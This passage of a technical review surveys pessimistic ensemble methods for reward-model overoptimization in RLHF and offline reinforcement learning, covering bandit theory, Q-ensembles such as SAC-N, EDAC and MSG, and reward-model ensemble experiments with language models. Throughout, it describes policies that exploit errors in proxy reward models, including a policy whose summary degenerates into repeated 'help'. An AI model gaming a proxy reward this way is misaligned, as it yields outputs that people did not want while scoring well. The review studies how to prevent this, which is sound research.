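The penalty has the same form as before, but Λ now sums δδᵀ over the comparisons, where δ is the difference between the two answers' features. An answer gets a large penalty if its features point in a direction that few comparisons have tested.

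Zhu and colleagues show why the penalty matters with an example of four answers. Leaving out a third feature that is always zero, the answers are:

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| X | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Z | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, all but one are between W and X. The last is between X and Y. Y is better than X by one point, but under the Bradley-Terry model X wins 27 percent of the time. When X wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight and usually picks W or X, losing at least 1. More comparisons between W and X don't correct this, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

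If we ignore a small regularizing term, the penalty on W and X is always at least κ, because only one comparison gives information about the first feature. The penalty on Z is κ/√(n − 1). With κ = 4, Z's lower bound typically rises above zero after about 1,600 comparisons. Y's score and penalty are both zero, so the pessimistic method tends to pick Y at first and Z later. Either choice loses at most 0.1. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues found that maximum likelihood kept producing poor policies, while the pessimistic version's loss shrank toward zero.

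The data cover Z, even though no annotator compared it with anything, because Z differs from Y in exactly the way W differs from X.

Since comparisons only reveal differences, the features need a reference point, just as the scores in an ensemble need a common zero. In the example, the reference is Y. In general, Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from all the features, and they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. A poor choice of reference can produce a huge penalty on an answer even if the comparisons show that it is better than the alternatives.

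Jiang and Xie describe a related option, maximizing the worst-case *improvement* over a reference policy. Keeping the reference policy gives an improvement of zero in every case, so the largest worst-case improvement can't be negative. The chosen policy is therefore never worse than the reference, provided that the truth is among the possibilities considered.

Later theory weakens some of the requirements. Jiang and Xie review a method that keeps every value function that is compatible with the data and judges each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. This *version-space* approach needs no margin for individual states and actions. In linear problems, the data need to cover only the average features of the policy one hopes to match, instead of every direction in which its features vary. However, finding the lowest value for each policy is a difficult optimization problem, and the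 neural-network versions use approximations that break the guarantee.

An ensemble can be seen as a substitute for the version space that takes less compute. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over several reward estimates, as Coste and colleagues did, after centring each estimate for each prompt. But a version space contains every function that fits the data, including the one that rates an answer lowest, and an ensemble of five trained networks may include nothing close to that function.

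### What fails for neural reward models

Hahami and colleagues connect their rules for combining an ensemble's scores to this body of theory. The rules do subtract a margin from a score, but they inherit the guarantee only if the margin is valid. This is a demanding condition, because it requires that no option be overrated by more than its margin. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, meeting it with 95 percent probability takes a margin of about 3.3 standard deviations for a hundred options, 4.4 for ten thousand and 5.3 for a million.

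Taking the minimum of five scores is like subtracting about 1.2 standard deviations from their mean. Even if the ensemble's spread matched the true error spread exactly, about 12% of answers would be overrated by more than that, and a search for high scores favors those answers. The minimum may still improve the choice, but it isn't the lower bound that the proof requires.

In linear models, bounding the error in the weights bounds the error for every possible answer at once, without counting the options. However, the margin grows with the number of features. Suppose a reward model has d = 4,096 features in its last layer and is trained on n = 100,000 comparisons. If all the features matter, the margin on a typical difference between two answers is about d/√n, or 13 points, before multiplying by the theorem's constants. A lead of 2 points already means an 88 percent preference, so a margin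 of 13 is useless. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to occupy far fewer dimensions, which would make the margin smaller.

The guarantee also assumes *realizability*, meaning that the model class contains the truth. In the four-answer example, suppose that Z is really worth −2 because of a flaw that neither feature captures. The comparisons between W and X come out as before, and Z's penalty still shrinks as those comparisons accumulate. The pessimistic rule then picks Z and loses 2 points compared with Y.

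Neural reward models don't satisfy the linear version of this assumption, because training usually changes the features along with the final weights. Zhu and colleagues leave that case open. A common shortcut is to compute the linear margin from a trained network's last layer. Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the guarantee, and Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary network features can produce misleading confidence. Recent work still makes similar simplifications. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) assumes a linear reward on top of a fixed encoder. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves its results for linear models and two-layer networks, and warns that this setting is not a realistic model of reward modeling.

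A more flexible model class is more likely to contain the true reward function, but it also contains many functions that fit the comparisons and disagree widely about unfamiliar answers. A valid margin would then be so wide that a pessimistic method would reject almost every answer unlike the training data. A narrow margin on unfamiliar answers requires an assumption about how the reward generalizes, which the comparisons can't confirm.

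Even with the right model class, Γ usually covers only the error that comes from having a finite number of comparisons. Write b(a) for the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, for instance because annotators are too easily impressed by a confident tone. The one-step proof then applies to R + b, the reward that the labels reflect, and the guarantee for the true reward becomes

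loss ≤ 2Γ(a*) + b(p) − b(a*)

The term b(p) is the amount by which the labels overrate the chosen answer. Pessimism removed the chosen answer's error from the bound, but b(p) brings part of it back. More comparisons of the same kind shrink Γ but leave b unchanged, and if all members of an ensemble learn the same bias, their disagreement won't reveal it. Subtracting the same safety margin from every answer's lower bound doesn't help either, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

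## Ensembles of value functions in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers have used pessimistic combinations of neural networks since at least 2018, without the valid margins that the theory requires. Their experiments are a good test of whether the penalty works anyway, because most run in simulators that compute the true reward, so no gold model is needed to approximate it. Value functions pose a difficulty that reward models don't, because a Q-function learns largely from its own estimates rather than from human labels.

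### How an error spreads

The data for training a Q-function are transitions (s, a, r, s′): in state s the agent took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The reward r comes from the data, but the other term is the network's own estimate, possibly for an action that never occurs in the data.

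Suppose a walking robot's dataset contains only gentle steps in state s′, each worth about 10, and the network estimates an untried lunge at 15. The policy is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, so it switches to the lunge. Every transition into s′ now has a target based on 15 instead of 10. With γ = 0.99, the actions that lead to s′ soon look almost 5 points better than they are, and most of the error spreads to the actions before those. A robot learning online would try the lunge, fall over and correct the estimate, but offline training collects no new data to correct it.

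Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. They trained a standard algorithm offline on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One dataset held a million varied steps, another held a second agent's experience as it learned, and the last came from an expert. In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, even when both used the same algorithm and trained on the same experience, and the main difference was which of them chose the actions. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon drifted to actions unlike the expert's, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

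An inequality in Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describes the spread. Let e_k(s, a) be the total error of the estimate after k rounds of training, and let δ_k(s, a) be the amount by which the latest fit misses its target. Then

e_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[e_{k−1}(s′, a′)]

If the error δ of each fit is at most 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the errors can add up to 10. For unfamiliar actions, δ may be far larger than 0.1, because training never reduces it there. Adding more expert data from a simulated running robot didn't help, and the learned policies still had negative returns and enormous Q-values. Kumar and colleagues also showed that large errors in a small grid world spread from rarely visited regions into well-covered ones.

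### From two networks to five hundred

The optimizer's curse operates at every update here, since the policy looks for the action with the highest estimate and the next target then uses that estimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, started from an older remedy called double Q-learning, in which one network selects the action and another evaluates it. If the two networks' errors were independent, the evaluation would be unbiased. But both networks learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so the evaluating network sometimes overrates the action even more than the selecting one does. Their solution, *clipped double Q-learning*, uses the lower of the two estimates:

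y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

In their efficient version, both networks train on this one target. The minimum may be too low, but they consider underestimation much less harmful than overestimation. The policy avoids underestimated actions, so the errors in those actions' values mostly stay out of later targets.

*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement-learning theory, rewrites the minimum of two numbers as their mean minus half the difference between them. Half the difference is also their standard deviation, so taking the minimum of two value estimates, as clipped double Q-learning does, is the same as subtracting one standard deviation from their mean.

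Researchers also applied the rule to offline learning, but mostly as an addition to methods that kept the policy close to the data. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, restricted the policy to actions that the data support and also took the minimum of several Q-functions. They found that taking the mean instead worked equally well, so the extra pessimism apparently added little to the restriction.

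An and colleagues removed the restriction and tested the minimum alone. Their method, SAC-N, is a version of the common algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) with N Q-networks instead of the usual two. They compared it with *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), the strongest earlier method on their benchmark. CQL lowers the values of actions the policy favors and raises those of actions in the dataset. The benchmark, D4RL, has six datasets for each of three simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

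| Method | Average over 18 datasets | hopper-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| SAC, two networks | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 61.9 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 100.3 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 101.6 |

The "medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, so SAC-N greatly outperformed the policy it learned from. The CQL figures come from An and colleagues' own reruns. CQL's original paper reported 86.6 on hopper-medium, still well below SAC-N's score. EDAC refines SAC-N.

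Taking the minimum works because the networks fit the same targets on the dataset's actions, so they agree on those actions but can disagree about others. With ten networks, An and colleagues found that random actions received a much larger penalty than dataset actions throughout training, and the gap widened as they added networks. An unfamiliar action loses little value if the networks agree about it, and SAC-N and EDAC chose actions further from the data than CQL did. A large ensemble didn't help CQL, whose score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 with two networks to 43.7 with a hundred.

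SAC-N's drawback was that it needed many networks. It used ten for one of the robots and 20 to 100 for another, but hopper needed 200 to 500, with 500 for hopper-medium. Taking the minimum penalizes value estimates more as the ensemble grows, so hopper may have needed so many networks because it required a larger penalty. Alternatively, the networks' standard deviation may have been too small where it mattered. An and colleagues found evidence for this second explanation.

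### Directions with too little disagreement

A robot's action is a list of numbers, such as the torque at each joint, so a policy can move away from a recorded action in many directions. The *gradient* of a Q-function with respect to the action describes how the estimate changes along each of them. Suppose that all the networks agree on the value of a recorded action a, and the policy moves a short distance k in direction w. The variance of their estimates at the new action is then approximately

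k² · wᵀVw

where V is the variance matrix of the gradients across the ensemble. If the gradients are closely aligned, there is a direction w in which wᵀVw is tiny. The policy can move that way almost without penalty, although no data support the move.

An and colleagues prove a version of this for gradients of length 1. If every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, then the variance in some direction is at most k²ε/d, where d is the number of action dimensions. This is because the total variance over all directions is at most ε, so the smallest of its d parts is at most the average, which is no more than ε/d.

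For example, suppose two networks have gradients (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) with respect to a two-dimensional action, giving a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their predictions differ along the second axis, so a penalty applies there. Both predict the same steep rise along the first axis, so their variance is zero in the direction that a policy trained to maximize Q-values would move.

On hopper-medium, the ensembles with closely aligned gradients produced the worst policies. An and colleagues therefore developed Ensemble-Diversified Actor Critic (EDAC), which adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the average cosine similarity between the networks' gradients at recorded actions. The networks can still agree on the value of a recorded action, but their differing gradients make them disagree about actions a short distance away. EDAC needed at most 50 networks on hopper, compared with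 500 for SAC-N, and GPU memory use fell from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes.

Ensemble size alone doesn't explain the result. With 50 networks, the score on hopper-medium was 7.3 without the diversity term and 101.6 with it. But too much diversity lowered the scores. When the term's weight was multiplied by five, the hopper-medium score fell to 75.5, and the score on data from a random hopper policy was 1.9, compared with 25.3 without the term.

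Rewarding the networks for disagreeing about values, rather than slopes, failed on the expert data for a two-legged walker. When the reward was weak, the Q-values exploded. When it was stronger, the standard deviation of the Q-values across networks was 15.1 for random actions and 10.6 for recorded ones, and the return was 368. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 10.5 and 1.2, and the return was 5,236. The penalty can guide a policy only if the networks disagree much more about unfamiliar actions than about familiar ones.

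One reservation about these scores is that An and colleagues chose the number of networks and the weight of the diversity term from several candidates. Someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't compare the candidates by running the resulting policies, as one can in a simulator.

### How a shared target can make the estimate optimistic

SAC-N and EDAC compute one pessimistic target and train every network on it, as clipped double Q-learning did with two. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this is a mistake. They compare two ways of training an ensemble Q₁, …, Q_N for a fixed policy π:

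independent targets: yᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

shared target: y = r + γ · [mean of Qⱼ(s′, π(s′)) − standard deviation of Qⱼ(s′, π(s′))]

The networks in an ensemble can learn from independent targets, where each uses only its own estimates, or from a shared target, where all use the same lower bound. In both cases the final estimate is the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. A shared target therefore introduces pessimism twice, during training and at the end, so one would expect it to be the more cautious method.

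The analysis uses infinitely wide networks, for which the result of training has an exact formula, and the networks differ only in their random initial weights. Take a dataset with many transitions, each leading to a next state and the policy's action there. After training, a network's estimate for each of these next pairs is a weighted sum of all the targets, plus a remainder left over from its initial weights. Write C for the matrix of weights, R for the list of rewards and uᵢ for network i's list of remainders. Repeated training passes values back along the transitions, and its accumulated effect is the matrix

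B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

When the values settle, the final estimates are

independent targets: BCR − √E[(Buᵢ)²]

shared target: BCR − B·√E[uᵢ²]

The squares and roots apply to each entry separately, and E is the average over networks. Both formulas start with BCR, the estimate without pessimism, and differ only in whether they apply B before or after measuring the spread. With independent targets, B first carries each network's remainders back along the transitions, and the formula then measures their spread. The root of an average of squares is never negative, so this penalty can't raise an estimate. With a shared target, the formula measures the spread first and then multiplies it by B. If B has negative entries, the product can be negative, and subtracting a negative product raises the estimate.

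Negative entries arise from extrapolation. Raising a point at one end of a straight-line fit can lower the line at the other end. Similarly, lowering the target for one transition can raise the estimate for another.

Suppose there are two transitions and γ = 0.5. Raising the second target by 1 point lowers the first estimate by 0.8, and all other weights are zero. The remainders have a spread of 1 for the first estimate and 3 for the second.

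1. The shared target lowers the second target by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
2. This raises the first estimate by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.
3. The final step subtracts the first estimate's own spread, which is 1.

The supposed lower bound is now 0.2 *above* the estimate without pessimism. With independent targets and uncorrelated remainders, it would be about 1.56 below.

To check whether such cases are rare, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated random problems with linear models. States and actions had 30 dimensions each, γ was 0.5, and the data consisted of five episodes of five steps. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and discarded the runs in which the values might not converge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the shared target gave at least one state-action pair an optimistic bonus instead of a penalty.

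This shows that the flaw is easy to produce, but the rewards in these problems were pure noise, and there were only 25 transitions in 60 dimensions. In the team's other toy problem, however, shared targets gave lower bounds that looked about as good as those from independent targets. In that problem, a policy moved steadily to the right along a line, and the data had a gap in the middle. Independent targets gave wide uncertainty to the left of the gap, where the policy still had to cross it, and little to the right.

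### Independent networks in the mazes

Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) fixes this problem with about two lines of code. It trains each Q-network on its own targets and uses the ensemble only to update the policy, which is trained to maximize the mean of the ensemble's Q-values minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple was 4 or 8 in the main experiments. MSG can also include a CQL-style penalty on actions outside the data.

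The hardest tests were D4RL's antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze from one corner to the opposite corner. The recorded runs follow arbitrary paths, so a successful policy has to join pieces of different runs. Because the robot gets a reward only near the goal, the goal's value also has to propagate back through a long chain of estimates. The table also includes implicit Q-learning (IQL), the strongest earlier method on these tasks.

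| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Most of the MSG entries also use the CQL-style penalty, so they don't measure the effect of the ensemble alone. The exception is the 72.6 on the large maze, which an ensemble scored without the penalty. Versions with a shared target failed completely in the mazes, with either 4 or 64 networks, whether the target used the minimum or the mean minus one standard deviation.

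An and colleagues' results show that a shared target can work. On D4RL's running and hopping tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a shared minimum over four networks did as well as MSG, but with 64 networks its performance dropped sharply on seven of twelve datasets. They describe these datasets as close to demonstrations for a policy to copy. Mazes require more planning from scattered data, so whether the ensemble's spread reflects later parts of the route matters more there.

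The two teams also report different effects of ensemble size. SAC-N needed hundreds of networks on Hopper, but MSG did no better with 64 than with 4 on the same family of tasks. This is probably because SAC-N can become more pessimistic only by adding networks, whereas MSG sets its multiplier directly. Even 500 networks give SAC-N a multiplier of only about 3. MSG did improve with size in the large mazes, presumably because the extra networks gave a better estimate of the uncertainty.

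Ensembles also need varied data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the CQL-style penalty could be necessary when the dataset held only expert behavior. They suggest that the networks can't make accurate predictions about poor actions without examples of them.

Sixty-four separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of one. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper designs that had worked in image classification and similar tasks:

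- *Multi-head* networks share everything except the last layer.
- *Multi-input multi-output* (MIMO) networks make several predictions in one pass through a common body.
- *Batch ensembles* share their main weights, and each member rescales them in its own way.

The multi-head version with 64 members ran at 88 percent of the speed of a single network. On the easier benchmark, the running and hopping tasks, the designs that save compute were competitive, and batch ensembles were the best of them. Those results would not have predicted what happened in the mazes, where these designs failed for most settings with either 4 or 64 members.

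### Penalties on predicted transitions

Another approach applies the ensemble to a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A policy can train on these predictions instead of in the real environment, but it can also exploit their errors, for example by finding a movement that the model wrongly predicts will launch the robot forward.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

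r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error. If it bounds that error and λ is large enough, a policy's return under the penalized model is never higher than its true return. The practical version has no such bound. Each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts a range of possible next states, and u is the largest spread that any one network predicts, not the disagreement between networks. Yu and colleagues intended it to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, while *VIPO* (2025), a later method of the same type, calls it "max-aleatoric". The distinction matters here too, because a network can predict a narrow range and still be wrong.

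The penalty nevertheless helped on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets when Yu and colleagues tested MOPO with and without it. The exception was a hopper dataset with much expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7, the version without the penalty 56.0, and plain copying of the data 111.9. In a harder test, the team took data from a robot trained to run and changed the rewards to include jumping. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best episode in the data.

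*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement between the models' predictions as a cutoff. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulated agent enters a state called HALT, which it can't leave and where it keeps receiving a low reward. MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, which MOReL's cutoff prevents. When An and colleagues reran MOReL on their 18 datasets, it averaged 65.1, about 20 points below EDAC. World models are still used, however. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a MOPO-style penalty for epistemic uncertainty with a different training algorithm from MOPO's, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and applies the method to physical robots.

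### Q-ensembles in 2026

Small ensembles have become common. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that existing offline algorithms keep two Q-functions and computes a lower confidence bound from them with little extra computation, though a standard deviation estimated from two values is very rough. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four networks predict the future cost of an action, such as damage or a safety violation, and a shield compares the highest prediction with the remaining budget. The paper presents this as a heuristic that makes underestimated costs less likely.

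Shared targets also remain in use despite the criticism. *GEM* (2026) trains all its Q-networks on one target and uses the minimum of their estimates in later calculations. The target comes from a separate value function, so the 2022 theorem doesn't apply directly, but the networks still don't carry their own uncertainty from one step to the next.

Other work tries to improve on taking the minimum. SAC-N can take the lowest value from a different network for each action, even though no single network assigns all those low values. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats the values of all the actions in a state as one list and considers a set of plausible lists, which allows for less extreme combinations. *UNIQ* (2026) argues that adding networks increases pessimism uniformly, and recommends using the computing power to calibrate the penalty to the errors it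 is supposed to cover. This is true of the multiplier, which is the same for every action, but the penalty itself still varies with the networks' disagreement, as An and colleagues measured.

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies heavy use of computing resources as the main drawback of ordinary Q-ensembles. It proposes a less demanding network with several inputs and outputs, related to the MIMO design that proved unreliable in the mazes.

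## Reward-model ensembles tested on language models

No simulator can compute the true quality of a chatbot's answer, so researchers testing ensembles on language models returned to the gold-and-proxy design. Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2023 and got very favorable results, but later comparisons have been much less favorable.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

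The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models. After training on 10,000 demonstrations, it wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback, and had been trained on human preferences. Human annotators often disagree a quarter of the time or more, so Coste and colleagues made a second version of the data with 25 percent of the labels flipped.

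The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. This is a simple *finetune ensemble*, a set of reward models that share their pretraining and differ only in later training.

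Some but not all of the five 44-million-parameter models led to overoptimization when used alone, even though they differed only slightly. The model with the highest error on held-out comparisons didn't cause overoptimization, so a developer couldn't have picked a safe model by checking its accuracy.

The best-of-n search went up to n = 12,500, a KL distance of about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter models, all three combining rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single model. Their final gold scores were about 30 percent higher with clean labels and about 75 percent higher with noisy ones. The two conservative rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, showed no overoptimization at any n, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

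Overoptimization was harder to eliminate with reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with PPO, the standard algorithm for language models at the time. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended with a clearly lower gold score. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable, and the team concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop training early.

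The method didn't require much tuning. Four models did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. Most of the tested values of λ worked well. The advantage over a single model persisted with 35 percent label noise, with different amounts of training data, and with reward models almost as large as the policy.

### Averaging and pessimism

The percentage gains are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75 percent gain, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be from 1.4 to 1.7, a 21 percent gain. Win rates avoid this problem. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter models, the gold model scored the ensemble's best-of-n answer higher than a single model's about 58 percent of the time, whichever rule was used to combine the ensemble's scores.

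Win rates also help to separate the effect of averaging from that of pessimism. The following table shows how often the ensemble's policy beat a single model's, in percent, with noisy labels and λ = 0.5:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

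In best-of-n, most of the gain comes from averaging. The mean of five noisy scores is usually more accurate than any one of them, so it ranks answers better even without a penalty. Under PPO, the penalty contributes more. With the smallest models, the mean was barely better than a single model, while the penalized version won 59 percent of the time.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean score, but only about 20 percent when it maximized the penalized score, even though λ was just 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the policy on answers that the five models score similarly, as intended.

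### Errors that the test leaves out

Keeping to answers the models agree on helps only if agreement indicates accuracy. This is more likely in the experiment than with human labels, because the gold model both labels the training data and scores the result. The labels therefore have no systematic bias, and the term b in the earlier bound is zero for every answer. The remaining errors come from limited data, label noise and the small size of the proxies. The experiment does not detect any bias that the gold model shares with human raters.

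The label noise is also of a mild kind. The flips are random and the better answer still wins 75 percent of the comparisons, so a reward model with enough data would rank the answers correctly. Human mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as choosing the longer answer when the content is hard to judge, and more data doesn't correct them.

The best-of-n test with clean labels was also easy because Coste and colleagues had difficulty producing any overoptimization within their limit of 12,500 samples, so they used noisy labels to illustrate it. The 30 percent gain with clean labels therefore reflects better ranking more than protection from exploitation. Each ensemble also had five times as many parameters as the single model it was compared with.

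### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Developers often collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help with this retraining. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of it. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the team trained a new reward model and then a new policy. The ensemble consisted of the reward models from all rounds so far, so its members had learned from different data.

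With reward models based on a 70-million-parameter network, the ensemble's mean did no better than the latest model alone, and a single model trained on the comparisons from every round did better than both. With a 160-million-parameter network, the ensemble's mean and minimum improved more than the other methods did, and by the fourth round they came close to the model trained on all the data. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method.

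For a developer who can afford new labels, this suggests using them to train one better reward model before building an ensemble. It doesn't fully answer the original question, because Wolf and colleagues didn't train several reward models within a round, as a direct counterpart of the 2023 design would have done.

### A larger policy and a rival defence

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ensembles on a 7-billion-parameter policy. The gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the proxies had 774 million to 2.7 billion. Each ensemble had four members that differed only in their seed.

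Dai and colleagues' own method, *behavior-supported policy optimization* (BSPO), uses token probabilities instead of disagreement to detect unfamiliar text. The reward model keeps its ability to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and is trained to do so on the text of the preference data. If the policy picks a token to which the model gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, the value function assigns a fixed low value to the text at that point, so the policy learns to avoid text unlike the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues also found that the proxy model's scores were less accurate on such text. During ordinary PPO, the proxy and gold models agreed on 72 to 76 percent of pairs of familiar text, but on only 58 to 62 percent of pairs of unfamiliar text.

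BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three proxies. Most of the other methods overoptimized, including both the variance-penalty and minimum ensembles. With the variance penalty, answers grew almost to the maximum length, as they did in ordinary PPO. One would expect this if all four models rewarded length. Taking the minimum led to shorter answers.

This finding may contradict the 2023 results less than it seems to. Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty as a separate method, which suggests that they ran the ensembles without one, and Coste and colleagues had also seen overoptimization when they used ensembles without the penalty. But the finding is still evidence against relying on an ensemble alone.

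The team also ran a test without a gold model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers. The following table shows how often each policy beat the starting policy, in percent:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, single model | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| PPO, minimum of an ensemble | 53.2 | 51.8 |
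| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

Using the ensemble prevented most of the decline seen with the single reward model, but the resulting policy was hardly better than the initial one. Dai and colleagues call this setting non-synthetic, but language models rather than people supplied both the preference labels and the final judgments. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which is closely related to the judge, so the two may well share biases.

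### Results with current training methods

Developers have since largely moved from PPO to *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes as the mainstream method. GRPO has no value function. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the policy still gets a full-sized update if the scores of eight answers differ by only a hundredth of a point, and for bad reasons. A variant called Dr.GRPO omits this division.

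Comparing answers within a group changes how an uncertainty penalty works. Write μⱼ for the ensemble's mean score for answer j and uⱼ for its disagreement. The quantity that drives the update is then

(μⱼ − group average of μ) − λ(uⱼ − group average of u)

A penalty that is equally large for every answer in the group cancels. If the policy has drifted so far that all its answers are equally unfamiliar, the ensemble may disagree strongly about each of them without affecting the update at all. The penalty can only favor the less contested answers among those the policy already produces. (PPO has the same limitation to the extent that its value function learns to predict the penalty.)

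Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared an ensemble of three reward models with ordinary Dr.GRPO, BSPO and two methods that need only one reward model. One of these, AdvPO, estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer. The other, the team's own SignCert-PO, gives less weight to answers that a small change in that layer would move from above the group's average to below it, or the reverse. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and following AlpacaFarm instructions. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, in percent:

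| Task and policy | Start | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
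| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, also used in the 2023 experiments, ordinary training left the policies worse than they started. The ensemble prevented this decline but brought no real gain. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four cases, and the smallest policy ended up far below its starting point. That policy's summary of a post by a teenager who doesn't know how to turn down a girl consists largely of the word "help". The gold model scored it at −16.6, compared with −8.6 for the summary from ordinary training.

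Ono and colleagues had used smaller reward models in the ensemble to keep the total number of parameters comparable, but the models' size doesn't explain the failure. Three full-sized models did no better on the smallest policy, with a win rate of 5.9 percent. The choice of gold model doesn't explain it either. When Gemma 3, a Google model unrelated to the others, judged the same policies, the ensemble won 3.5 percent of the time and Dr.GRPO 13.3 percent.

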